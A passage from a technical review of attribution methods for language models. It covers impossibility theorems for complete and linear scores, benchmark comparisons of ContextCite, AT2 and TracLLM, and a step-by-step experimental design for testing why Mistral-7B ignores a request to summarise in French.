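where $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the head's attention to that part, averaged over the response. They fitted the coefficients to the results of real deletions, and the scores then worked on new prompts. It is still unclear whether the heads with high coefficients cause the output, since a head could also earn one by attending to the same tokens as the heads that do.

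### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some scores can't be used to answer certain questions, however carefully they are computed. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

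The question is how the output would change if one input changed by a given amount, for example whether it would rise or fall. A model with a single input shows the difficulty. With a baseline of 0, completeness forces the score at $x = 1$ to equal $f(1) - f(0)$. These three functions all get a score of 1:

| Function | Slope at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 |
| $2x - x^2$ | 0 |
| $3x - 2x^2$ | −1 |

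A score can therefore be positive whether the output rises, stays level or falls near the actual input. Because of linearity, the same problem occurs in models with many inputs, and neural networks are flexible enough to represent such functions.

Bilodeau and colleagues consider a test that uses the scores to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as whether the output is rising or falling. Its sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which it gets each kind right, in the worst case over all the models allowed. No test based on complete and linear scores can guarantee that these two rates add up to more than 1. Guessing without the scores already gives a total of 1. For example, guessing "falling" with a probability of 0.3 is right 30% of the time for falling outputs and 70% of the time for rising ones.

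The theorem assumes inputs that vary continuously, but deleting words leads to a similar ambiguity. Suppose a prompt asks twice for a summary in French. One model writes in French only if both requests are present, and another needs only one. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give each request a score of 0.5 in both models. Deleting one request stops the first model from writing in French and has no effect on the second.

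The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every model in a large class, so it doesn't show that integrated gradients are wrong for Mistral-7B on a particular prompt. Gradients correctly describe very small changes, and the common methods all work for linear models. The theorem doesn't apply to Rollout and Influence because they are not complete in this sense, but that is no evidence in their favour. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times with the relevant changes. Answering "what would happen without the word 'French'?" takes one extra run.

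*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when two inputs carry nearly the same information, one model may rely on the first and an equally accurate model on the second. A complete ranking of the inputs that is the same for both models must then be wrong about at least one of them. This is a reason not to transfer explanations from one model to another, but it doesn't prevent explaining a single model. *Surrogate Fidelity* compared the effects of deleting text across pairs of language models. The median agreement was 0.451 out of 1 for sentences and 0.168 for single words. The effects mostly matched in how far a deletion moved the hidden state, but much less in whether it moved towards "yes" or "no".

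### Recent comparisons

ContextCite is the simplest of the methods fitted to deletion results. It removes random sets of sentences from the context, records the probability $p$ of the original response each time, and fits a linear model to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The fit tends to set most sentences' weights to zero, and each sentence's weight is its score. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients and deleting one sentence at a time on three datasets.

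ContextCite needs a new set of runs for every response. AT2, a later method based on attention, fits its coefficients once, using about 64,000 runs of the model, and can then score a new response in less than half the time of a single run. In the AT2 study, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2 was about as accurate as ContextCite when ContextCite used many deletions, and consistently better than average attention or gradients.

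Methods score well on both evaluations if they predict the effects of deletion, which these two methods learn to do. Trinh and colleagues show how much the ranking depends on the test. Besides LDS, they measured a model's question-answering accuracy with only the top passage ($U$) and without it ($R$), each as a share of the accuracy gained from the full context. The last two columns give $\sqrt{UR}$.

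| Method | LDS, Llama 3 8B | LDS, Qwen3 32B | Accuracy test, Llama 3 8B | Accuracy test, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| AttriBoT | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| TracLLM | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| TokenShapley | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

ContextCite is best at predicting changes in probability, while TracLLM, which searches long contexts for influential passages, is best at finding the passage that matters for a correct answer. Part of the difference may come from the data, since the LDS columns use news summaries and the other columns use cybersecurity questions.

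A ranking based on averages can also depend on one dataset. Huang and Chan report that their method, which combines gradients with attention, had the highest average comprehensiveness on both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B. In one of the two models, that lead depends on BoolQ, where scores were several times higher than on the other datasets. Without BoolQ, the average is 0.55 for their method, 0.57 for plain attention in the last layer and 0.50 for random scores. On short film reviews, random scores ranked first in one model and second in the other.

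Results for parts of the network vary between tasks as well. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested how well a model performs with only its highest-ranked heads and feed-forward blocks. Gradient times input did about as well as integrated gradients on subject–verb agreement (1.10 to 1.26, compared with 1.10 to 1.27), but on arithmetic it scored only 0.14, while integrated gradients scored 0.91 to 1.20.

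For models that reason before answering, attribution works better when credit passes through the intermediate text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) does this with graphs whose nodes are tokens, whereas the nodes in Anthropic's graphs are features. The token graphs beat direct attribution to the prompt in all 40 tests on two 8-billion-parameter models, by 11% on average.

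These comparisons mostly score facts and passages in the context. The hidden instructions in ContextCite's test are the closest to a user's request, but the test used only instructions that the model had obeyed.

### Testing one claim from start to finish

One might claim that a 32-layer model such as Mistral-7B answered in English because the instruction to use French faded by layer 20. For this to be true, the final position must have had information about French and lost it by layer 20, and this loss must have caused the model to answer in English.

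To keep length from affecting the result, cut several hundred English articles to 1,000 tokens. Sample ten summaries of each, and call an article a success if at least eight are in French and a failure if at most two are. Then prepare four versions of each prompt, with the same number of tokens:

| Prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "Summarize in French" | The case to explain |
| "Summarize in German", "Summarize in Spanish" | Separating French from other language requests |
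| "Summarize in brief" | A baseline that requests no language |

On a separate set of successful articles, average the final-position hidden states for each prompt after every layer. Let $d_\ell$ be the direction, scaled to length 1, from the average for German and Spanish to the average for French. The French signal in a test article is

$$s_\ell = \frac{\big(h_n^{\ell}(\text{French}) - h_n^{\ell}(\text{brief})\big)\cdot d_\ell}{\lVert h_n^{\ell}(\text{French})\rVert}$$

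Using a German run as the baseline would leave a large difference even if the French signal had faded, as long as the German signal survived. The division prevents growth in the hidden state from looking like a stronger signal. As with any probe, $d_\ell$ needs a control with shuffled labels, and a model with random weights should show no signal specific to French.

Four interventions then test whether the signal matters:

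1. In the failures, replace the final position's state after layer 20 with the one from the "brief" prompt. This detects any information about French that $d_\ell$ misses.
2. In the successes, stop the final position from attending to earlier tokens after layer 20, except the beginning-of-text marker, so that the attention sink stays in place. This detects information that arrives later, whether from the instruction or from copies in the article.
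3. In the failures, add enough of $d_{20}$ to raise the signal to its average level in the successes. As controls, add a random vector of the same length and the corresponding vector for German.
4. In the successes, lower the signal to its average level in the failures.

After each intervention, the experimenter measures the gap between the logits of likely French and English first words, then lets the model finish the summary and checks its language. The experimenter also measures the signal in layers 21 to 32. If later layers restore what the fourth intervention removed, an unchanged summary is due to self-repair and doesn't count against the claim.

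| Measurement | Expected if the claim is true | Result against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Signal in the failures | Rises in earlier layers, then falls close to zero by layer 20 | Matches the successes at layer 20, or never rises |
| State from "brief" in the failures | Logit gap hardly changes | Gap moves towards English as much as in the successes |
| No attention after layer 20 in the successes | First word stays French | First word becomes English |
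| Signal restored in the failures | French about as often as in the successes, with no such effect from the controls | Still English, or a random vector works equally well |
| Signal lowered in the successes | Mostly English | Still French, without self-repair |

Researchers should fix the thresholds before the experiment. For example, they could reject the claim that the instruction faded if the signal at layer 20 is at least 80% as strong in the failures as in the successes, and the 95% confidence interval for that ratio lies entirely above 50%. If restoring the signal then fixes the failures, the claim should still be rejected, because an extra push towards French may help regardless of what caused them. If the signal never rises in the failures, the instruction failed to arrive rather than faded.

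Showing that English words rank highest in the model's intermediate predictions at layer 20 would not support the claim, because in Nie and colleagues' experiment successful answers differed from failed ones only in the last few layers. If Mistral-7B behaves similarly, the French signal at layer 20 may well be as strong in the failures as in the successes. That would refute the claim and suggest that the failures arise in the last layers, where the request for French competes with the English of the article.
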